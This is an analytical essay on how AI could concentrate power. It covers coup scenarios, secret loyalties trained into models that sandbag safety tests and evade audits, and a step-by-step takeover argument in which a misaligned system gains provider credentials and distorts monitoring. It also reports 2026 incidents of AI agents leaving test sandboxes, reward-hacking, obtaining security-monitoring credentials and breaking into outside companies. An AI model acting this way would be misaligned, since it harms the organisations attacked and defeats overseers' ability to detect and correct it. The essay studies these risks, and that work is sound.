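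In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

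Government testers have examined an earlier version, GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. All these cybersecurity results predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have changed.

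A model that is six months behind can still be very capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A three-month lag hardly matters for drafting letters or summarising camera footage, and a customer who loses access to a closed model can find an adequate replacement for these tasks. But whoever has the best model for finding security flaws could use it to break into systems months before defenders have anything equivalent. That advantage is temporary, although a new closed model may renew it before it runs out.

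These figures may also understate the closed developers' lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the largest open-weight models are expensive to run. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each its weights would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte chips. Most users would have to rent that hardware, often from the same large clouds that supply OpenAI and Anthropic. They could at least choose their cloud and take the model with them if they switched.

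The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few developers continuing to release them. Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, can't take back weights people have already downloaded, but they could keep their next models private. If every developer did that, people could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, but within a year it would be more than 15 months behind.

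## How a holder of both could escape the checks on its power

A company or government that holds both sensing and influence capabilities still has to reckon with courts, elections, reporters, rivals and its own staff. The argument from abuse concludes that it could get past them. The argument has four premises:

1. Sensing and influence together give a holder more control over people than either gives alone.
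2. Rulers currently need many people to cooperate with them, and AI could remove that need.
3. Someone who had this opportunity would use it.
4. That person or group could then entrench their power, which means using it to make their own removal very difficult.

The first three premises would be enough for a serious abuse of power. The fourth is needed only for the claim that the abuse would last.

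### Choosing whom to act on

Suppose a regime wants to stop protests in a city of a million people, 1,000 of whom organise them. It has enough police to detain or threaten 2,000 people. If the police choose at random, they will reach about two organisers.

The regime then gets software that reads everyone's messages and flags likely organisers. It flags 90% of organisers (its sensitivity) and 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate), or 900 organisers and 9,990 other people. The police can act on only 2,000 of these 10,890 people, so they reach about 165 organisers.

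A second reading could use different data, such as phone locations. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, both readings flag 810 organisers and about 100 other people, and the police can act on all of them.

| What the regime has | People flagged | Organisers reached | Other people hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | None | 2 | 1,998 |
| One reading | 10,890 | 165 | 1,835 |
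| Two readings with identical errors | 10,890 | 165 | 1,835 |
| Two independent readings | 910 | 810 | 100 |

In symbols, the number of organisers reached is

$$R=sn\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{K}{sn+f(N-n)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the population, $n$ is the number of organisers and $K$ is the number of people the police can act on. The regime flags a share $s$ of organisers and a share $f$ of everyone else. Requiring two independent readings to agree squares both shares. This reduces $s$ only from 0.9 to 0.81, but it reduces $f$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

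The regime needs both capabilities. It needs a list to reach more than two organisers, and police to stop anyone on it.

The second reading helps this much only because its errors are independent of the first's. If the same model reads the same messages twice, it will probably mistake the same joke for a call to riot both times, and the regime will be left with the same 10,890 names. In most real cases, the errors partly overlap. Someone who shares a flat with an organiser might look suspicious in both their messages and their phone's movements. If the second reading repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, the police would reach about 426 organisers.

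Monopolisation matters here because a holder with messages, phone locations and camera footage can check each against the others, which a firm with only one of these can't do.

Organisers might notice the arrests and change their behaviour, perhaps by leaving their phones at home or writing in code. If this cut the sensitivity of each reading to 50%, both readings would flag 250 organisers, far fewer than 810 but still 125 times as many as the police would reach by chance.

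The example's error rates are also only illustrative, and a real detector might be much worse, since a regime has few confirmed organisers to train it on. The arrests could also turn friends and relatives of the 100 people who had done nothing into organisers. How much these problems matter is an empirical question, and there is some evidence from China.

### Face recognition and protest in China

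Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether face recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020 to government purchasing records. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of the almost three million contracts in those records with face-recognition firms. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

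When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A simple comparison between places is therefore misleading, because those with the most AI also tend to have the most unrest.

Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police purchases can't affect. Thunder, for example, helps predict where unrest will occur on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They used 18 weather measurements to predict how much unrest each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) would have. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

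An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools also made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not from some general advantage of well-run cities.

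This is the best evidence for the first premise, but it supports only part of that premise. The results show that two parts of a sensing capability, collection and interpretation, work much better together. Every prefecture had police who could make arrests, so the study had no cases of sensing without influence to use as a comparison.

The estimates are also uncertain. For AI alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of roughly half. The police chose where to put the AI, so places with more of it may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. In average weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras had more unrest than others, probably because police buy these systems where they expect trouble.

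Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. The study doesn't show whether the police arrested organisers or frightened people into staying at home. It also can't show that AI would help a leader escape courts and elections, because China's government already faced few such checks.

The study weakens the idea that competition between suppliers protects the public. At least 1,095 face-recognition firms won public security contracts, so no supplier had a monopoly, but the state was still the holder because all these firms worked for it.

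### Why rulers need other people

Large projects depend on many people. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Apollo programme, which needed up to 400,000 workers at its height. They count aligned goals among the requirements for control, because a government or company can't reliably achieve anything if the people who carry out its plans want something else. A plan to seize power also depends on the people who carry it out, and many more of them are likely to object than in an ordinary project.

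Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or warn others about it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence and gives the most detailed account of how AI could change it.

Suppose an illegal order requires 100 officials, each of whom has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. If obedient AI systems do the work of 95 of them, the chance rises to $0.98^{5}$, or 90%. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but each official the leader replaces is one fewer person who might object.

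There are already small signs of AI replacing police officers. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one person.
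- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people rely on.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, design weapons or break into computers.

The way coups succeed now shows why these would matter. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is already with them. People start to believe this if nobody contradicts it. Davidson thinks 10% of the armed forces could be enough if the rest did nothing.

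Suppose 60 of a country's 100 senior officers oppose a coup, but each will resist only if they expect at least 30 others to. All 60 will resist if they know each other's views, but none will if each believes they are almost alone. A plotter with access to the officers' messages could work out who the 60 were, and control of their communications would let the plotter stop them from finding one another. Forethought imagines a version in which the whole army takes advice from one AI system, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone the coup has already succeeded.

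Some coups don't involve soldiers. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how civilians could lose control of a state's computer systems, notes that democracies now decline this way more often than through classic coups.

AI could help such a leader use powers that already exist. A tax authority with enough staff to investigate a few hundred people a year might use AI to investigate every donor to the opposition. A leader could also use obedient AI systems to replace the officials who run elections, or who might leak an improper order.

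Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument to the whole economy. He thinks democratic institutions survive partly because elites depend on everyone else to work, invent things and fight wars. If AI and robots did all of this, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or tolerate elections. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil money instead of taxes become less accountable to their citizens. Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

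### Whether AI would really free a ruler

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still depends on whoever supplies and maintains the machines. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* makes this point using political scientist Milan Svolik's work on why rulers both need and fear the people who use force for them. AI makes the state more capable but the ruler more dependent on AI agents and their providers. SpaceX's power over Ukraine's drones shows how serious that dependence can be.

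This is a good reason to think rulers will always need some people's cooperation. But a president who has to win over one chief executive and a few dozen engineers is much less constrained than one who needs 100,000 soldiers. The constraint is weaker still if the person seeking power already runs the provider.

Another reason for doubt is that AI systems may refuse illegal orders. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military and government systems follow the law as well as their orders. AI could be a better safeguard than soldiers, because if one copy of a model refused an illegal order, the others probably would too. The same uniformity would be disastrous if the model had learned to obey such orders. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the president's instructions.

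A war or other emergency could lead a government to deploy such systems before anyone had decided what they should do when the president and the courts disagree. This is hard to specify even in calm times, because each side in a constitutional crisis usually claims that the law supports it.

Finally, all three of Forethought's routes require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when the report came out. AI has improved a lot since then, but replacing an army also requires machines that can do what soldiers do. Using AI for surveillance or selective tax investigations requires much less, so I expect the second premise to come true for office work well before it does for combat.

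### Secret loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. It matters because the apparent holder of a capability may not be the real one. A ministry might believe that it directs its AI system, when the system would obey someone else at the crucial moment.

Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be in the best position to arrange this. In its scenario, the chief executive first replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model helps train its successor and passes on the loyalty. Several generations later, the government and army buy systems descended from it. Such systems could also deliberately perform badly in safety tests, or give the chief executive's opponents poor advice.

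A loyalty like this would reach furthest if every ministry bought its AI systems from the same provider. With several independent providers, someone would have to corrupt each of them, and an uncorrupted system from one provider might expose a corrupted system from another.

Forethought wrote in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because such deception was still easy to discover and training a model to do it took a lot of technical work. The threat therefore depends on how much companies automate AI development and whether detection improves as quickly as concealment. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside questioning rarely exposed hidden loyalties in small test models, while checks of the training data did find them. If this holds for larger models, a ministry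 that can only question its AI system has little protection.

### Whether anyone would try

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year, so plenty of people have evidently been willing to take power by force. But that rate isn't useful for the United States, where several leading AI companies are based, because coups are very rare in robust democracies. American generals have had tanks for a century without using them to take over the government.

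Generals in stable democracies have refrained from seizing power partly because their soldiers would probably have disobeyed. If AI gave them an army that never refused orders, their past restraint would be a much weaker guide to what they would do.

Small risks also add up. If ten people each had a 1% chance per year of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one would try within 20 years would be $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. With one such person, it would be 18%. By this measure, having fewer holders is safer, although a single holder would face fewer rivals able to stop them.

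Forethought suspects that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. If so, the third premise depends heavily on the second, and modest obstacles could prevent many attempts, even if a determined person could get around them.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions another possible deterrent. People who suspect their AI systems are misaligned may hesitate to use them in a coup, because the systems might turn on their users. This risk would probably deter cautious people more than reckless ones, and it would do less to stop a leader who only used AI to find opponents.

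Abuse can also begin without a plan to seize power. A government might buy AI to catch tax cheats, then use it on a hostile newspaper whose accounts are untidy, and then on the newspaper's lawyers. Each step could look justified to the people taking it. This gradual version of the third premise is easier to believe than one that involves a would-be dictator, and it has more precedents.

### How long it could last

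If the checks failed, people might still restore them later, but Grey and Segerie argue that entrenched power would threaten this recovery. Abolishing slavery and winning votes for women required people to change existing power structures through campaigns, elections or sometimes revolution. With perfect surveillance and automated enforcement, the authorities of the time might have prevented both.

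80,000 Hours and Forethought explain how AI could block several of the ways in which regimes have lost power. Each explanation leaves a gap.

| Threat to the regime | How AI might remove it | Why the threat might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and protests | Machines do the work and police find organisers early | Some essential work may still need people |
| Betrayal by allies | AI systems replace the officials and officers | Whoever maintains the systems could redirect them |
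| The ruler's death | AI systems go on pursuing the ruler's goals | Heirs could fight over who directs the systems |
| Foreign rivals | One country becomes stronger than all the others | Rivals could catch up first |

The last row matters most to whether the holder's power becomes permanent, because a regime that controls its own people can still lose a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the leading country or company could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by exploiting new sources of power before anyone else. How likely this is depends on how far ahead the leader gets and how long it stays there, and no one can predict either with much confidence.

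There is some evidence that political control and AI development can reinforce each other. Beraja and colleagues found that firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest. Much of the extra software was for commercial customers. Unrest therefore led the police to buy software, and these purchases helped the firms develop better products that the police could then buy. But the study covers only a few years and one technology, so although it shows a process that could help a regime last, it doesn't show that any regime has become harder to remove.

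*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats humanity as permanently disempowered only if it loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Concentration alone doesn't establish this or any other catastrophe. People may give AI systems a great deal of authority and still keep the right to overrule them, the option to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

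By that standard the fourth premise is the weakest, because nobody has observed an entrenched AI regime and every row of the table contains a serious uncertainty. But a regime can be terrible without being permanent. The Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years and, by 80,000 Hours' figures, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians.

A completely secure ruler might also be less cruel. 80,000 Hours points out that regimes often censor and torture people to stay in power, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to do so. Such a ruler would have equally little reason to keep people fed or healthy, so their welfare would depend on the ruler's character.

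### Expert estimates

Someone who finds each premise fairly plausible may still think the whole argument unlikely. For example, they might give the first premise a probability of 90%, the second 40%, the third 60% and the fourth 30%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The first three premises together then give a probability of about 22% for serious abuse, and all four give about 6% for entrenched abuse. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out other ways power could become concentrated that don't fit the four premises.

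*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which pooled the judgements of 272 experts, provides the closest thing to a real estimate. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11%. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

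The 18% figure covers more than the abuse of power described in the argument from abuse, so it doesn't estimate how likely that abuse is, and certainly not how likely permanent entrenchment is. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and the category included unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert who expected AI to make a few companies very rich at everyone else's expense could give a high rating without expecting a coup.

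The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some had volunteered, and each estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about. The study notes that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records. There are no past cases of AI-driven power centralisation from which to calculate a rate, so the experts had little to check their judgement against. Their ratings are a good reason to take the risk seriously but add little to the evidence for any particular premise.

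### Power that nobody abuses

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to unchecked power even if its holder never misuses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master may live much as they please, but they are still unfree because they need the master's continued permission to live that way.

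Suppose the company in the imaginary town of 50,000 people kept the traffic moving for 30 years and never looked at a resident's messages. If only its good intentions prevented it from doing otherwise, Pettit's view implies that it would still dominate the residents. They would also have reason to stay on good terms with it, so a reporter might drop a story about the company without receiving a threat.

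This argument requires that the holder can act without an effective check. It doesn't need the third or fourth premise, since nobody has to abuse the power or make it permanent. Boston's traffic engineers can reject Google's recommendations, so Google doesn't dominate them in this respect, however good its data is. Ukraine's army was in a worse position in 2022 because its Starlink coverage depended on decisions that its generals had no part in, even on days when the service worked perfectly.

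Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere. On their view, a company that will almost certainly leave the residents alone reduces their freedom very little. Pettit answers that people can often make interference less likely by flattering whoever has power over them, but a slave does not become free by charming his master.

Pettit's answer is persuasive about slavery, where the master controls almost everything, but it is less clear how much domination matters when the power is small. A company that could delay drivers for five minutes wrongs them much less than one that could read their messages and cut off their phones. But domination of this kind can exist now, with ordinary cameras and contracts, whereas an AI-enabled military coup would need technology that may be years away. It also has a more direct remedy, because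 a court or regulator that can actually overrule the company reduces its domination of the residents even if the company keeps all its cameras.

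## Failures, thefts and misaligned systems at a dominant provider

A provider can do serious damage through software faults, break-ins or misaligned AI systems even if all its staff are honest. How much a monopoly adds to this danger depends largely on whether several providers would fail separately or together.

### One provider or five

Suppose a million people use an AI service to arrange their medical appointments, and every provider of such a service fails on 1% of days. If one provider serves everyone, all million people lose the service on one day in 100, an average of 10,000 people a day. Five providers with 200,000 users each have the same average (5 × 1% × 200,000), but if their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail on the same day is one in 10 billion.

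| | One provider | Five independent providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people affected per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that somebody loses the service | 1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that everybody loses it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |

Everybody would lose the service three or four times a year with one provider, but only about once in 27 million years with five. With five, failures would be smaller but more frequent, occurring on about 18 days a year instead of four.

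This is a good trade if harm grows faster than the number of people affected. When one provider out of five fails, its users can switch to another or phone their clinics, which can probably cope with the extra calls. In a total failure, there is no working provider to switch to, and a million people phone at once. If harm rises with the square of the share of people affected, a total failure does 25 times as much harm as the failure of one provider in five. Average harm with five providers is then about a fifth of that with one.

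Splitting a service among several providers helps only where one can stand in for another. Otherwise, it can make stoppages more frequent. A hospital might need its records, phones, pharmacy, scheduling and door locks all working at once. If it bought each from a different provider, it would have to stop on 4.9% of days, compared with 1% if one provider supplied everything.

### Shared suppliers and the Amazon outage

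The figure of 1 in 10 billion is far too optimistic for real providers, because they share suppliers. Suppose a tenth of each provider's failures start in a cloud that all five rent. All five then fail together on about one day in 1,000. That is a tenth as often as a single provider fails, but ten million times as often as if the five failed independently. Adding more providers on the same cloud would hardly reduce the rate.

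Amazon's cloud had a failure of this kind on 20 October 2025, in its data centres in northern Virginia. Amazon's account of the outage describes a program that updates the internet addresses of an important database. Three copies of the program ran separately, so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy was running slowly and replaced the current addresses with an old set. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left the database with no address, so other software couldn't find it.

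The three copies ran independently, but they all edited the same records. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but knock-on faults continued until about 15 hours after the outage began. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports about more than 3,500 companies. Amazon's Ring doorbells and Alexa assistant failed, and so did Signal, an encrypted messaging service run by a non-profit that rents computers from Amazon. A household could therefore have lost a sensor, an assistant and private messaging on the same morning.

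The failure at Amazon's Virginia data centres was far from total. Most of Amazon's other regions kept working, as did other companies' clouds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, lists "market concentration and single points of failure" among AI's systemic risks, and the Virginia data centres are a fair example of a single point of failure.

### Algorithmic monoculture

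When many organisations rely on the same model, it can make the same mistake for all of them while appearing to work normally, so the failure is harder to notice than an outage. The use of one algorithm by many decision-makers is called *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

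Here is a simplified version. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A firm's own staff put the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the outstanding candidate ends up far down the list. Each firm's chance of hiring that person is:

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
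| This firm uses its own staff | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate. If both had relied on their own staff, each would have had a 42% chance. With two separate rankings, the second firm often notices the outstanding candidate when the first has missed them, and one of the firms hires that person 84% of the time. This falls to 80% when the firms share a ranking, because a mistake by the algorithm misleads them both.

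The same arithmetic applies to sensing. Two police forces searching for a missing child could do better with two unrelated face-recognition systems that each succeed 60% of the time than with one shared system that succeeds 80% of the time.

The loss in this example is only four percentage points, and it would disappear if the algorithm were right 85% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. So the theory gives a reason to value independent judgement, but it doesn't show that a better shared system is generally a bad idea.

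Averages can also hide what happens to particular people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that systems with shared components tend to reject the same individuals. If one bank's software wrongly rejects someone, applying to another bank that uses the same software is unlikely to help.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from a different provider avoids this problem only if its model makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a 349-model leaderboard, where questions usually had ten possible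 answers, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

After allowing for differences in accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate two models were, the more alike their mistakes tended to be, even when the models came from different companies. Customers who all choose the best available models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of providers.

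Kim and colleagues also had models rank real CVs for the same job, with each simulated employer interviewing the top quarter. Even when 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked interviewees independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably a poor fit, and 20 careful human recruiters might have rejected them too.

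The same difficulty affects the multiple-choice results. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who have never met will often make the same mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the excess agreement researchers find can change drastically depending on how they define independence and which models and questions they choose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But errors can also correlate because unlikely events surprise every sensible forecaster. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no data.

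In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which of 38 models would fail alike. They accounted better for tempting wrong answers by using other models to estimate how often each question attracts the same mistake. They then measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which works better when the answers have more structure in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of tests, though the relationship was modest. Teams of five models picked for variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams, a much smaller gain than independent errors would bring.

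Copies of the same model provide even less protection. If $N$ forecasters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of one model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. A provider therefore gains little by having its model check its own work many times rather than once.

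AI-written software has a similar weakness, because different versions of a program don't fail independently. Engineers sometimes run several versions and accept the majority's answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of three AI-written versions achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When a single model wrote all three, the figure was below 30%. As an illustration, if three programs each fail 1% of the time, a majority vote would fail about 0.03% of the time with independent failures, but about 0.6% with only 43% of the improvement. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that versions written by human programmers don't fail independently either, and that using several versions can still be worthwhile.

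These results make it quite likely that rival models share many blind spots. But nearly all the results come from tests, and a wrong answer to an exam question is very different from a fault that stops two companies' products in the same week. There is much less evidence about faults of that kind.

### The theft of Verkada's camera feeds

Centralised storage also increases how much a thief can take in one break-in. Verkada, an American company, sells security cameras that customers view through its cloud. In March 2021, hackers told Bloomberg that they had found the username and password of a Verkada administrator exposed on the internet. The account let them watch live video from about 150,000 cameras in hospitals, prisons, schools, police stations and businesses, including Tesla. They could also open customers' archives and run their own software on some cameras.

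One password gave the hackers a sensing capability that few police forces could match. They would have needed thousands of break-ins if each building had kept its recordings on a separate, well-protected machine. The hackers seem mainly to have wanted publicity, and they lost access soon after Bloomberg contacted Verkada. A foreign intelligence agency with the same password would probably have kept its access secret.

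### What a misaligned system could inherit

The hackers didn't have to install any cameras, because Verkada and its customers had already done that. The argument from takeover applies the same reasoning to an AI system:

1. A dominant provider gives an AI system access to its own computers, for example to write and run software.
2. The system pursues a goal that nobody intended, and having more information or control would help it do so.
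3. It has, or can get, the credentials that the provider's staff use to read records, change defaults and send updates.
4. It can then observe and act wherever the provider can.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates an AI system's capability from its access to the outside world and its persistence, meaning its ability to keep operating. A monopoly mainly affects access and persistence. It puts many sensors and controls within reach of a single set of credentials, though it doesn't make a system misaligned or clever.

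Dependence on one provider also makes a misaligned system harder to switch off. If a town's ambulances, traffic lights and payments all depend on that provider's computers, shutting those computers down would itself endanger people. Officials might hesitate for days, especially if they weren't sure anything was wrong and a replacement would take months.

Chin and colleagues list distorted sensing among the ways people can lose control. If a misaligned system could alter the output of the provider's own monitoring tools, engineers who rely on those tools would have trouble detecting the misalignment.

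Having several providers offers a partial defence. If each has an even chance of noticing an intruder, a system that must capture five one after another has a 3% chance of doing so unnoticed, compared with 50% for one. This calculation again assumes that the chances are independent, so 3% is too low if all five providers use the same security software. Having five providers also creates five chances for a misaligned system to appear, although each system would start with less power.

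### AI agents that broke into other companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking ability with its usual safeguards turned off. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

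The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. After an alert on 27 June, staff had already found suspicious activity by the agents but decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended.

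Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

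These incidents are good evidence for the third step of the takeover argument. An AI system can acquire credentials its developer never meant it to have, including inside the developer's own cloud, and the developer can miss the signs for weeks. It was reasonable to call this speculation before 2026.

They are much weaker evidence for the second step. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the OpenAI agent had not gone rogue and had basically cheated. A system that hacks a company to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep control of it afterwards. However, a system equally willing to ignore boundaries would be dangerous if it had a long-lasting task, such as keeping a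 service running at all costs.

Neither company reported that its agents had taken over a service on which the public depends. The tests asked for hacking and ran without normal safeguards, so six runs in 141,006 is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents would do this. On 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing both companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

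Tieman and Markou point out that hundreds of agents coordinated in the Hugging Face break-in. Few refused to take part, which shows how near-identical agents can go wrong together.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and investigated it with open-source models that it controlled. This is one reason to have several capable organisations. If Hugging Face had depended on OpenAI for its defences, it would have had to trust the company whose agents were attacking it.

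### Whether large providers are safer

In the failure example, every provider was equally reliable, an assumption that favours the small ones. A large provider can afford spare data centres and engineers who work through the night. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of days, while five small providers each still fail on 1%. The large provider then leaves an average of 1,000 people a day without service instead of 10,000.

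If the small providers fail independently, they still almost never all fail on the same day, whereas the large one fails completely on one day in 1,000. But if they all rent a cloud that fails on one day in 1,000, they lose that advantage too. Total failures are then about as common as with the large provider, which is ten times more reliable on average. Small providers are safer only if they don't share infrastructure and a total failure would be much worse than many partial ones.

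Large companies often have better security as well. Claude got into the three organisations using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over as many as 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 factory-set passwords. The devices had many separate owners but shared the same weakness, so the attackers could capture them almost as if one company had held them all.

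The break-in at OpenAI shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee good security, and a large provider is also a more valuable target. Suppose a thief wants a million people's records, held either by one large provider or by 100 small ones. Breaking into the large provider costs $5 million, and breaking into the small ones costs $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The thief would spend half as much to steal the records from the large provider, even though breaking into it costs 50 times as much as breaking into any one small provider.

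AI could reverse that result by making repeated attacks cheap. If an agent could reuse what it learned from the first small provider to break into each of the others for $10,000, the thief would pay about $1.1 million to break into all 100, and the records would be safer with the large provider.

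## Governments and providers: who can direct whom

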